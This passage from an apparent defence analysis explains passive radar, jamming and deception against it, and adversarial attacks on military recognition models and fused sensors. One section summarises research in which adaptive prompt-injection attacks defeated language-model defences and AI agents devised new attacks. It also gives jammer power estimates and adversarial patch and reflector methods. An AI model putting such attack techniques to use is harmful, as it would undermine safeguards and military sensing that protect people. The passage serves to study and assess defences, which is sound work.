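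Altitude also limits forward scatter. If both stations are on the ground, an aircraft 10 kilometres above the middle of the baseline would have to scatter the wave 44 degrees from its original direction for it to reach the receiver. Forward scatter is therefore most useful for detecting low-flying aircraft as they cross the baseline.

### How a passive radar processes a broadcast

A passive radar's operators don't choose the signal, so the receiver first has to work out what the transmitter sent. Speirs, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of DVB-T Passive Radar Simulated and Measured Bistatic RCS Values*, describe this process in a trial that Swiss and German defence researchers ran in 2015. The transmitter was a television mast at Donaueschingen in southern Germany, 54.4 kilometres from a receiver called LORA-11 on a Swiss airfield. Eleven of the receiver's antennas searched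 for echoes and a twelfth collected the broadcast itself. Software decoded the digital television signal and encoded it again to produce a clean copy, called the reference signal.

Software normally then removes the direct broadcast from the search antennas' signals, because it swamps the echoes. If an aircraft with an RCS of 10 square metres were 60 kilometres from the mast and 20 from the receiver, the direct signal would be about 600 million times as strong as the echo. The software estimates how much of the reference signal is present at each short delay, and subtracts it along with reflections from hills and buildings. Speirs and colleagues left this step out because it can make the measured echo strength fluctuate. Mountains between the mast and the airfield had already weakened the direct signal more than a hundredfold.

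Correlation then finds the echoes. An echo from a moving aircraft is a faint copy of the reference *r*(*t*), delayed by τ and shifted in frequency by *f*. For each combination of delay and shift, the software multiplies the received signal *s*(*t*) by a matching copy of the reference and adds up the result:

χ(τ, *f*) = ∫ *s*(*t*) *r*\*(*t* − τ) e^(−2πi*ft*) d*t*

(The asterisk marks the complex conjugate.) Where the copy matches an echo, the contributions add up, while noise mostly cancels. The gain over noise is roughly the signal's bandwidth multiplied by the time over which the software adds. The Swiss trial used a bandwidth of about 9 megahertz and added over 0.57 seconds, for a gain of about five million.

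Bandwidth also determines how finely the radar can separate echoes by path length, and here broadcasts differ greatly.

| Broadcast | Typical wavelength | Bandwidth | Smallest difference in total path |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM radio | 3 m | 0.05 to 0.15 MHz, depending on the programme | 2 to 6 km |
| Digital radio | 1.5 m | 1.5 MHz | 200 m |
| Digital television | 0.6 m | 9 MHz | 33 m |

The correlation produces a map with delay on one axis and Doppler shift on the other. A detector compares each cell with the average of its neighbours and reports the cells that stand out. In the Swiss trial, the researchers set the threshold so that noise would exceed it in one cell out of 100,000. A map with half a million cells would still contain about five false detections, and the software produces a new map about every half second.

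Association means deciding which detections belong to the same aircraft. It is hardest with digital broadcasts, because neighbouring masts often send the same programme on the same frequency. Three aircraft lit by three such masts produce nine echoes, and nothing in an echo identifies its mast. The software has to try combinations and discard those whose ellipses don't meet.

Finally, a tracking filter predicts where each aircraft's next detection should appear and corrects the prediction when the detection arrives. False detections rarely follow a plausible path for long, so the filter drops them.

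### From Klein Heidelberg to a trial over Switzerland

Passive radar is older than stealth. During the Second World War, German crews on the Atlantic coast ran a passive system called Klein Heidelberg, which used the British early-warning radar network, Chain Home, as its transmitter. Chain Home lit up the whole area in front of it instead of sweeping a narrow beam, so the Germans didn't need to know where a beam was pointing. The pulse that reached them directly from Chain Home gave them the timing.

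Britain had no good countermeasure. Switching off Chain Home would have removed Britain's own early warning, and transmitting noise on the same frequencies risked interfering with British receivers too. The chaff that British bombers dropped over Hamburg didn't help either, because its strips were the right length for German radars with wavelengths of about half a metre, while Chain Home's waves were more than ten metres long. Those long waves also made bearings much too coarse for aiming guns.

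Interest revived when computers became fast enough to correlate broadcasts. In *Countering stealth with passive, multi-static, low frequency radars* (2010), Kuschel, Heckenbach and colleagues at the German research organisation Fraunhofer argued for using digital radio broadcasts to detect low-flying stealth aircraft. They combined calculations of multistatic RCS and simulations of low-altitude coverage with measurements from an experimental receiver. Digital radio suits this purpose because it has many transmitters and a wavelength long enough to make shaping less effective. But twelve years later Speirs and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, wrote that few studies had tested the anti-stealth argument by experiment.

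In their own trial, the researchers directly measured the bistatic RCS of a Pilatus PC-12, a single-engine turboprop with no stealth features. Instruments on board recorded the aircraft's position and attitude. The radar's typical error was 14.2 metres in total path and 3.9 hertz in Doppler shift. The researchers then simulated the aircraft's bistatic RCS along the same flight and compared the simulation with the measurements.

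The simulated and measured values agreed poorly, but the simulation was better at predicting when the radar would fail. The radar never detected the aircraft when the simulated echo was very weak, although a strong simulated echo did not guarantee detection. Bistatic RCS was also extremely sensitive to angle. To keep the error in the simulated value below 50% in nine cases out of ten, the researchers would have had to know the elevation of the incoming wave to about a fiftieth of a degree. At one point in the flight, the simulated RCS varied by a factor of more than a thousand within a single television channel. This was one flight past one transmitter, but it gives an idea of how irregular an echo a defender would be trying to detect from a stealthy shape.

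The radar also lost the aircraft when it turned. If an aircraft accelerates during the half-second correlation, its Doppler shift changes and the echo smears across several cells of the map. With this receiver, an acceleration of about 2 m/s² in the total path length is enough to move the echo by a whole cell. An aircraft banked at 18 degrees accelerates sideways at 3.2 m/s², and a fighter can turn far harder. The simulated RCS was also low during the turn, and the receiving antennas were less sensitive in that direction.

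### Twinvis and BAE's portable receiver

The best-known current system is Twinvis, made by the German company Hensoldt. It uses FM radio and digital television signals. In November 2018 the German Air Force spent a week using it to track all air traffic over southern Germany. *German Air Force jumping on passive radar* (Sprenger, 2019) reports that the defence ministry didn't answer questions about the results, but that the air force had begun the formal process for buying passive sensors. It also notes that nobody had published data on how passive radar performs against stealth aircraft.

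Hensoldt says its Twinvis passive radar tracked F-35s as they left the Berlin air show in 2018. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, replied that the jets carried radar reflectors and had their transponders on, according to *Hensoldt unveils a deployable package of its Twinvis passive radar* (Höller, 2023). The reflectors may matter less than Lockheed implies, because small reflectors that work well at centimetre wavelengths return little at the wavelengths Twinvis uses, half a metre to three metres. The transponders are the better objection, because they showed anyone listening where to look. In any case, tracking an aircraft as it leaves a known airfield reveals little about the range at which Twinvis could find one on a combat mission.

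The performance figures also come from industry. Diehl, which makes the IRIS-T SLM air-defence system, claims that Twinvis can track more than 180 objects in three dimensions out to 250 kilometres. Hensoldt told Höller that four customers had ordered a transportable version and that it expected more than 100 orders in all. The company gives the system the modest role of filling gaps where active radars can't operate and directing active radars so that they need to transmit only briefly. In 1999 Dani's crew used their P-18, which did transmit, in much the same way.

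In November 2026 the British company BAE Systems announced a passive radar small enough for the boot of an SUV. *Ny radar kan oppdage droner i det skjulte* ("New radar can detect drones covertly") (Brombach, 2026) reports BAE's claims that the radar uses television, radio and mobile-phone signals to track anything from small drones to large aircraft and measure their speed, direction, distance and height. BAE also says the radar is safe to use in residential areas and much cheaper than existing products. *UK passive radar hunts drones without transmitting a single signal* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the price at a tenth of the usual cost. These are still the vendor's claims, and BAE plans to test the system in the field with civilian and military partners over the coming year.

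The range equation is a reason for some caution about the drones. Suppose a receiver can just detect an airliner-sized RCS of 10 square metres when the target is 50 kilometres from both the transmitter and the receiver. For a drone of 0.01 square metres, the product of the two distances has to be about 32 times smaller. If the drone is 20 kilometres from the transmitter, the receiver must be within 4 kilometres of it. That is enough to guard a power station, but covering a region would take a great many receivers, so their price matters more than their size.

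### Jamming a receiver whose position is unknown

Baker and Griffiths describe passive receivers as "largely immune to jamming" in *Bistatic and Multistatic Radar Sensors for Homeland Security*. That holds for a stand-off jammer, which depends on a directional antenna. A 20 dB antenna gain multiplies the power reaching a radar at a known location by a hundred. The jammer's crew lose most of that gain if they don't know where the receivers are, or if they know there are several in different places.

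An aircraft that jams to protect itself is in a much better position. For a jammer of power *P*j and gain *G*j on the target, the ratio of jamming to echo at the receiver is

*J*/*S* = 4π *P*j *G*j *R*T² / (*P G*T σB)

The receiver's distance from the aircraft doesn't affect how strong the jamming is relative to the echo, because both travel the same path from the aircraft to the receiver. The crew can therefore jam the receiver without knowing where it is, as long as they are far enough from the transmitter.

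The Donaueschingen mast radiates the equivalent of about 40 kilowatts in every horizontal direction. Suppose an aircraft with an RCS of 10 square metres is 60 kilometres from the mast, and the detector needs an echo about 20 times as strong as the noise left after correlation. Even with the correlation gain of five million, a jammer that radiates about 2 watts into the television channel in all directions would hide the aircraft, and a stealthy aircraft would need less. Jamming all 28 channels of the European television band would take about 65 watts. American aircraft carried 400-watt jamming pods over Vietnam, so a similar pod built for those frequencies could easily supply that power.

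A single passive receiver is quite easy to jam. But when an aircraft jams in every direction, a network of receivers in several places can use the jamming signal to locate it, as emitter-locating stations do.

Deception has a similar problem. A repeater on the aircraft can return a delayed copy of the broadcast, which appears to come from a target further away. But the copy reaches each receiver from the aircraft's true position, so the differences between the arrival times are still correct and contradict the false range. Deception works better against a single receiver with several transmitters. The jammer can then delay each channel by a different amount and make the ellipses meet at a false point, although the bearing is still correct.

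Attackers can get around both problems by putting the jammer on a separate drone. EurAsian Times' *Disrupting Enemy Defenses, Leonardo Unveils 'Lethal' EW System* describes BriteStorm, a jammer from the Italian company Leonardo that fits on a small drone and is cheap enough to lose. Leonardo claims it can fill radar screens with false aircraft from close range. Against a hidden receiver, a jammer ten times closer needs a hundredth of the power, and defenders who locate it find only the drone. But the attackers must still know roughly where the receivers are or send enough drones to cover the area.

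### Borrowed transmitters, clocks and missiles

Passive radar's main weakness is that it depends on other people's transmitters. Broadcasters aim their antennas at viewers on the ground, so aircraft at high altitude receive less power. When an FM station switches from music to speech, its bandwidth narrows and the radar measures distance less precisely. Deserts and open sea have few transmitters. Television masts are also easy to target because they are tall and fixed, and their locations are public. In April 1999 NATO aircraft destroyed the television tower on Mount Avala, near Belgrade, for reasons unrelated to passive radar. The strike would still have deprived any passive radar that depended on the tower of its signal.

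A defender can avoid depending on broadcasters by supplying its own transmitters. A multistatic radar can have several military transmitters well behind the front and silent receivers further forward, and losing one transmitter doesn't disable the rest. The transmitters give radar-homing missiles a target again, but each is cheaper to replace than a complete radar, and its crew can be stationed away from it.

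Such a system also needs close synchronisation. The receiver needs the time each pulse left, the direction of the transmitter's beam and, to measure Doppler shift, the phase of the wave. If the transmitter sweeps a narrow beam, the receiver has to follow each pulse with its own beam, a technique called pulse chasing. For a pulse 30 kilometres away and travelling across the receiver's view, the beam may have to swing by more than half a degree every microsecond, which only an electronically steered antenna can do. Satellite navigation signals now provide a common clock cheaply, but an opponent can jam them too. Passive radars avoid part of the problem because each receiver gets its timing from the direct broadcast, although receivers that pool their measurements still need synchronised clocks.

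Data links are another point of attack. If the receivers report by radio, an opponent can locate their transmitters or jam the links. Buried cable avoids this at fixed sites, but a receiver in a car cannot use it. If the links fail, each receiver still has its own ellipses and bearings, but the network can no longer compare them across receivers to locate jammers or expose false echoes.

Guiding a missile requires more than any of these trials demonstrated. Height is the least accurate measurement because the transmitters and receivers are all near the ground. For an aircraft 1 kilometre up, 60 kilometres from the mast and 20 from the receiver, the Swiss trial's error of 14 metres in total path would by itself cause a height error of about 210 metres. At an altitude of 10 kilometres, the height error would be about 20 metres. At low altitude, a command-guided missile like the SA-3, whose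 warhead has to explode within tens of metres of the target, could not rely on such a measurement, but a missile with its own seeker could. Twinvis was at first available only as part of the IRIS-T system, whose missile homes on heat, so neither the radar nor the seeker transmits, and stealth shaping gives no protection in the last few kilometres.

### Hidden receivers, exposed masts

An attacker's radar-homing missiles and radar warning receivers lose almost all their value against the defender's separate receivers, and stand-off jamming loses most of its value. How much stealth shaping loses depends on how many transmitter-receiver pairs the defender has and how widely they are spread. Self-protection noise jamming still works, but it reveals the aircraft to a network of receivers. Multistatic radar therefore passes the first test of a way out of the jamming contest more convincingly than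 infrared sensors do, because it also works through cloud and at longer range.

This kind of radar may or may not pass the second test, forcing the opponent to change architecture, depending on its transmitters. If it relies on a handful of television masts, an air force can bomb them with weapons it already has. If it uses dozens of varied transmitters, some of them the defender's own, the attacker would need to change architecture, either to an aircraft with a low RCS at nearly all angles and at long wavelengths or to a force of expendable jammers.

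Costs also favour the defender, though by less than the price of a receiver suggests. If BAE's figures are right, a receiver will cost a small fraction of what an active radar costs, and a defender can scatter spares and decoys among the real ones. But destroying a mast with a guided bomb is cheap too, at least when the mast is within reach, and repairing a mast takes far longer than moving a receiver.

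It is too early to know how long the advantage will last. The public record contains no well-documented case of a modern passive radar leading a missile to a stealth aircraft. IEEE AESS noted that few bistatic systems had got beyond the demonstration stage, and cited the radar engineer Nicholas Willis's remark that interest in them rises and falls about every fifteen years. The orders for Twinvis suggest that some air forces intend to keep the equipment this time, but they aren't evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who had planned a campaign with it in mind.

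## Why learned perception is in a similar contest

The contest between radar and jamming continued because each side could study what the other had fielded and build countermeasures tailored to it. An adversary facing a military recognition system can do the same, and can do much of the work on a computer.

### How an attacker searches for an error

A recognition model is a very long formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is an image, in the form of a list of brightness values, and its output is a score for each possible label, such as "truck" or "tank". Engineers train the model by adjusting its numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are on labelled examples. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, write the attacker's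 problem essentially as

max over δ of E[*L*(*f*(*T*(*x* + δ)), *y*)], with |δ*i*| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the input, and ε limits how much any single value can change. *T* is whatever happens to the input before it reaches the model, such as a change in distance, lighting or radio noise, and E is the average over those possibilities. An attacker who paints a vehicle has to account for *T*, though one who can alter the image file directly can ignore it.

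To solve the problem, the attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each value would affect the loss. The attacker moves every value slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates and repeats. Each change may be too small to notice, but the changes all push the model towards the same error, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to change.

Calculating the gradient requires a copy of the model. An attacker without one can train a substitute and rely on the errors it makes carrying over to the original, which researchers call transfer. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, measured how much secrecy protects the defender. Their small model correctly labelled 73 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard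 collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. An attacker with a full copy cut that to 8 percent, and one who knew neither the model's design nor its training data cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, although the researchers caution that the two sides' training pictures were very similar.

### Why fixing known attacks leaves others open

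A defender who discovers an adversarial example can label it correctly and add it to the training data. The retrained model will usually handle that example, but the attacker can run the search again on the new model. If each of 3,072 input values can move up or down by a fixed amount, there are about 10⁹²⁵ combinations, and no training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with language models. One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded 2 percent of the time, but a search adapted to the defence succeeded 96 percent of the time. The paper notes that work on image models had already shown the same thing. Adversarial training, which calculates fresh attacks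 against the current model throughout training, does help, but it protects only against the kinds of change used in those attacks.

Researchers therefore judge a defence by how well it performs against an adaptive attacker. Under the rules in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker acts after the defender, and may attack again if the defender then changes the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) collects the results of the main tests on image models, and Nasr and colleagues have added a test on language models.

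| Year of test | Defences tested | Defences bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 methods of detecting adversarial images | 10 |
| 2018 | 9 defences accepted at a leading conference | 7, wholly or in part |
| 2020 | 13 defences published from 2018 to 2020 | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 defences for language models | 12, most with success rates above 90 percent |

The seven defences that failed in 2018 had made the gradient hard to calculate but had not removed the errors that attackers use it to find, so attackers estimated it in other ways. Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still bypassed thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests.

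These counts show that a designer's own report of success is weak evidence. For most of the twelve language-model defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The counts don't show that every defence fails, because the researchers chose which ones to attack. Adversarial training, for example, has kept much of its measured benefit.

Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. That is becoming less true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the code of real published defences, and the agents broke 13 to 21 percent of them without help. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) invented attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. They did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, but a real attacker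 would have such a library too.

### Is the contest unwinnable?

No one has conclusively shown that defenders cannot win. Doing so would require proving that errors within an attacker's reach are unavoidable, and the existing proofs depend on assumptions that real images may not meet.

One argument is that in a space with many dimensions, even a small region of error lies close to almost every other point. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and that a model is wrong about 1 percent of them. At least 99 percent of all inputs then lie within about 0.08 of an error, although two random inputs are typically 1.4 apart. No training method can avoid this without eliminating nearly all the errors. But photographs of vehicles occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space of possible images, where the result need not hold.

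Another argument is that accuracy can conflict with robustness, the ability to stay correct under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, which assumes that the data contain one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue points to the right label 95 percent of the time and the attacker can't change it. Each weak clue is only slightly informative, and the attacker can reverse it with a small change. A model can reach 99 percent accuracy by combining all the clues, but an attacker can then reduce its accuracy to 19 percent or less. A model that uses only the strong clue scores 95 percent with or without an attack. On these assumptions, a model can be robust, but it loses some ordinary accuracy.

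Experiments also suggest a limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and training data, and predicts that it will level off at about 90 percent. In a small test, people's accuracy on the attacked images also levelled off near 90 percent. Some of the attacks had changed the pictures so that they no longer matched their labels, so the last 10 percent is partly a flaw in the benchmark. But the predicted growth is so slow that the researchers consider it impractical to get much closer to the limit by scaling alone.

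Measured robustness is well below 90 percent. Bunzel reviewed 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models against the same four attacks. The best CIFAR-10 model labels 75.3 percent of images correctly when the attacker can shift each brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand categories, the best score is 62.1 percent with shifts of up to 4 steps. Without an attack, these two models score 93.6 and 78.8 percent, while the best undefended models score 99.5 and 91 percent. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the scores may understate what is now possible. They may also overstate real robustness, because a fixed set of attacks can miss errors that an adaptive attacker would find.

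The scores also apply only to small changes spread across a whole image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training against one kind of change gives little protection against others, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can withstand a large painted pattern. Some defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it typically covers only changes too small for a person to notice.

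Calling the contest "unwinnable" is therefore too strong. No proof rules out a robust model for real images, but nobody has built one in more than a decade of trying.

### Failing in the worst case and failing in war

These tests count an image as a failure if any permitted change to it causes an error. A commander needs to know how often an opponent can cause such an error with a real object in the field, and how much each error matters.

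Natural noise rarely forms an adversarial pattern, so civilian users may seldom meet one. Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy, argues in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022) that armed forces can't count on this, because their opponents have the time and ability to design such attacks. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, urges Australia itself to specialise in undermining other countries' military AI because it can't match their spending.

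An attack doesn't have to work every time to be worth using. Jamming pods over Vietnam didn't stop every missile, but air forces still considered them essential. A surveillance system, however, may get many chances to recognise the same target. If an attack works 70 percent of the time and each look at the target is independent, the target has less than a 3 percent chance of escaping recognition in ten looks. A missile seeker with two seconds to select a target may get only one independent look.

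### RAND's test of the attacker's difficulties

The RAND study aimed to measure this practical side, using the electronic warfare of the Second World War as its model. The main lesson Zhang and colleagues draw from that contest is that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. To react, a force has to notice that an opponent has defeated one of its systems, withdraw the system and field a replacement. The average response time in early 1944 was 45 days. For AI, Zhang and colleagues expect a countermeasure to take days or weeks to develop and a software update only hours to install.

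An attack on a recognition model may take much longer to notice than radar jamming. A radar operator can see noise jamming on the screen, but when an attacker successfully hides a vehicle from a recognition model, the image simply carries no alert. The researchers write that how long the attack went undiscovered would depend partly on luck and on how often people checked the system's results.

In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. They assume that the other side can't break into the searcher's computers and must change something physical instead.

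For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property in high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patterned patches against three detection models, with full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches on the real Jeep worked much less well. At 100 feet, they caused the models to detect two objects instead of one, which disrupted the detection but didn't hide the vehicle. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns clearly, but the models could still locate the Jeep.

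Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from a distant aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which would be useless for a moving vehicle. The limit depends on how many pixels cover the pattern, not just on distance, so a longer lens would make the pattern effective again. But an attacker can't choose the defender's lens, height or viewing angle. A defender can also run the model on each image at several scales, and a pattern is unlikely to work at all of them.

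The researchers add that even an attack with a 99 percent success rate would let a model recognise a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video. They state that this figure assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the view changed enough to give the model a new chance only once every ten seconds, the average wait would be about 17 minutes.

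The researchers simulated corner reflectors for imaging radar, which combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, as much as many bombers. Reflectors placed on vehicles lowered the model's score for finding and identifying the vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100, while reflectors scattered around the scene had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. The researchers warn that a bright reflector would draw attention to whatever it was meant to hide.

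In their speech test, an adversarial attack lowered a speaker-identification system's accuracy from 82 percent to 70 percent. Cruder methods lowered it further, to 56 percent when the researchers added static and to 32 percent when they slightly reduced the recording's sampling rate. An opponent would have little reason to use the adversarial attack.

Overall, the study finds that attempts to hide objects this way pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. It doesn't cover decoys, which might be easier because an opponent only has to trigger enough false alarms to overwhelm the people who check them. The camera evidence also comes from one vehicle and one method of making patches. The researchers are optimistic about retraining, which is consistent with the record of broken defences. Retraining defeats a particular pattern, and the attacker then has to calculate and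 paint another. How long each round of this countermeasure cycle takes depends largely on how quickly the defender notices the attack.

### Camouflage, reflectors and radars that learn

More recent tests have addressed some of the difficulties that RAND identified, but only in simulation.

Most adversarial patterns are conspicuous, which matters if people also check the images. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, presents a method for making patterns that resemble ordinary military camouflage. It fixes a printable set of colours in advance and optimises only the layout of the coloured patches. The researchers applied the patterns digitally to the clothes of computer-generated people. In the best case, a detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding people accurately, was 0.70 with a random layout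 of the colours and 0.26 with the optimised layout. The patterns also worked against related detectors not used in the design, with an average drop of about 0.37. But changing the colours removed most of the effect, so fading, mud or unusual light might do the same to real clothing. The researchers left physical tests for future work.

Earlier simulated attacks on imaging radar assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, dropped that assumption. They calculated positions and orientations for four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across, on and around a military vehicle. A model that identified vehicles with 99.6 percent accuracy then misidentified 69.1 percent of those it had got right, averaged over a wide range of viewing angles. With randomly placed reflectors it misidentified only 7.4 percent, so the effect came from careful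 placement and not just from the extra bright spots. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 percent. The vehicle still shows up in the image, though, and a wrongly labelled bright object may attract a second look. Lemeire and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated this kind of attack against a real radar in flight.

Jamming can also include an attack on AI. Some new radars use a learned model to recognise the type of jamming they are receiving. Xing and colleagues, all at China's National University of Defense Technology, added a small disturbance to the jamming signal to make the model misidentify it, which could cause the radar to lose track of its target. They calculated disturbances on each of nine models and tested them on the other eight. The disturbances succeeded 67 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. When the two models came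 from different design families, success ranged from about 43 to 77 percent. The false echoes also remained at full strength after the radar's normal processing, so the original deception still worked. The tests were all run in a computer simulation that included timing errors, phase shifts and noise.

RAND's Jeep test is the only one of these military-style tests that used a real object and a real sensor, and the attack lost most of its effect. The newer methods model more of the physical world, which may reduce that loss, but nobody will know by how much until someone tries them outdoors.

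### What a way out would require

The four tests for an exit from the radar contest also apply here. Attackers already have gradient searches, substitute models and the patterns these produce. A defence removes most of the value of these tools only if they still fail after attackers have studied it. Keeping the model secret doesn't achieve this, because attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one too.

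At present, an attacker can usually answer a new defence by including it in *f* and running the search again, which in radar terms is a change of settings. To force a change of architecture, a defence would have to require the attacker to do something that more calculation can't achieve, such as forging a second kind of physical signal at the right place and time, or breaking into the defender's network.

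The opponent's cheapest adequate reply may have nothing to do with machine learning. If a defence stops every adversarial pattern but a tarpaulin still hides the vehicle, the opponent will use a tarpaulin. The defender's disadvantages include lower accuracy in normal use, where the best defended ImageNet model is about 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended one.

The duration test should start when a defence first faces an informed opponent, and in war a defence may count as broken even if attacks on it succeed far less than 90 percent of the time. Most published defences have done badly by this measure. The paper that broke seven of the 2018 defences appeared in February of that year, more than two months before the conference that had accepted those defences.

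## Whether combining sensors provides a way out

A pattern that fools a camera usually has no effect on a radar, so an attacker should have to do more than recalculate the pattern to fool a system that combines the two. Engineers have relied on this idea in self-driving cars for years, and nearly all the public experiments on attacking combined sensors therefore come from that field. The results depend on how the system combines its data and on whether one object can fool several sensors at once.

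### Where the data meet

Most of the experiments use a camera and a lidar, a sensor that times laser pulses to measure the distance to thousands of points. Engineers can combine the two at an early, middle or late stage of processing.

In early fusion, the system merges the data before it recognises anything. One detector in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the known positions of the camera and lidar to project every lidar point onto the photograph. Each pixel then has five values: the usual red, green and blue, the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and a measure of how far away the nearest real lidar point was. A single model processes all five.

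In middle fusion, each sensor has its own network, which turns the data into features, numbers that describe what the sensor has picked up. The system joins the two sets of features, and further layers turn them into detections. Engineers usually train all of this together. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, use a simplified layer to explain the risk. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are camera features and *b*₁ to *b*₃ are lidar features, each fused feature is a weighted sum:

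*c* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*b*₁ + *w*₄*b*₂ + *w*₅*b*₃

An attack that changes *a*₁ by Δ changes *c* by *w*₁Δ, and the lidar features don't cancel the change. Suppose a system computes *c* = 0.3*a* + 0.7*b* from a camera feature *a* and a lidar feature *b*, and reports a vehicle when *c* is above 0.5. A vehicle normally makes both features equal to 1. If the camera doesn't detect the vehicle and *a* is 0, *c* is still 0.7. But an attacker who can push *a* down to −1 lowers *c* to 0.4, and the system doesn't report the vehicle even though the lidar measured it correctly.

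In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and a rule combines the results. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, gives a typical rule. The system projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image and compares it with the camera's box. It treats the two boxes as one object if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. Two boxes ten pixels square and offset sideways by two pixels share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, a score of 0.67. An attack on the camera can't change what the lidar's detector reports, but it can change the combined result.

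Some systems use a cascade, in which one sensor picks out areas of interest and the others examine only those. If the first sensor misses a target, the others never look for it.

(Researchers use these names loosely. The design that Wang and colleagues call late fusion joins features, so it counts as middle fusion here.)

### The case for fusion in numbers

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains that fusion works as a defence on the assumption that the attacker leaves at least one sensor alone. Some way of combining the data could then always use that sensor to get the right answer. However, the system still has to work out which sensor to trust.

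Suppose an opponent tries to hide a target from three sensors, and each misses it with probability 0.2. If the misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. Now suppose the sensors also share a weakness that the opponent manages to exploit 10 percent of the time, and that all three then fail together. The chance that they all miss becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107

which is 13 times higher. Extra sensors barely help, since even ten of them would leave the figure at 0.1. A designer in this position gains more from removing the shared weakness than from buying a fourth sensor.

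These figures assume that the system reports a target whenever any one sensor does. That rule makes it hard to hide but easy to create false targets. If each of the three sensors independently has a 0.2 probability of accepting a false target, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Requiring all three sensors to agree makes false targets harder to create but hiding easier.

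| Rule for reporting a target | Real target missed, independent sensors | Real target missed, with the shared weakness | False target accepted, independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.8% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 19.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 53.9% | 0.8% |

The right rule for combining sensors depends on whether a missed detection or a false one would do more harm. A missile-warning system might accept any one sensor's report, while a weapon choosing its own target might need all three sensors to agree. An opponent who learns the rule can choose the easier attack, using decoys against the warning system and concealment against the weapon. A majority vote has no such obvious weakness, but it is only moderately good for either job.

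All of this assumes a miss rate of 0.2. Researchers have measured how far an attacker can raise that rate.

### Attacks on a single sensor

The best evidence for fusion comes from Wang and colleagues, who built fused and single-sensor versions of the same detector and tested them on recorded drives from the self-driving company Waymo. Without an attack, average precision was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for feature fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the lidar alone. When the researchers attacked only one sensor, the fused models were usually more accurate than a model that used that sensor alone. Early fusion was the most robust when the attack could alter the whole image. A second set of recorded drives gave similar results.

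Their attempts to harden the fused models mostly backfired. Adversarial training against attacks on the whole camera image cut the early-fusion model's score on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the model more vulnerable to all but the strongest of those attacks, and much more vulnerable to attacks on the lidar. One plausible reason is that such training makes the model rely less on the camera and more on the lidar, so errors in the lidar data do more damage. Training against attacks on both sensors together worked better, but Wang and colleagues found it added only a little robustness.

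Cheng and colleagues used a stronger attack, a conspicuous patch on the target. They added it to the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged. In six models that combine the two sensors at an early or middle stage, the target's average detection score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, compared with a fall from 0.955 to 0.095 in a camera-only model. Fusion therefore preserved slightly more of the score, but the average was still below the 0.3 needed for a detection.

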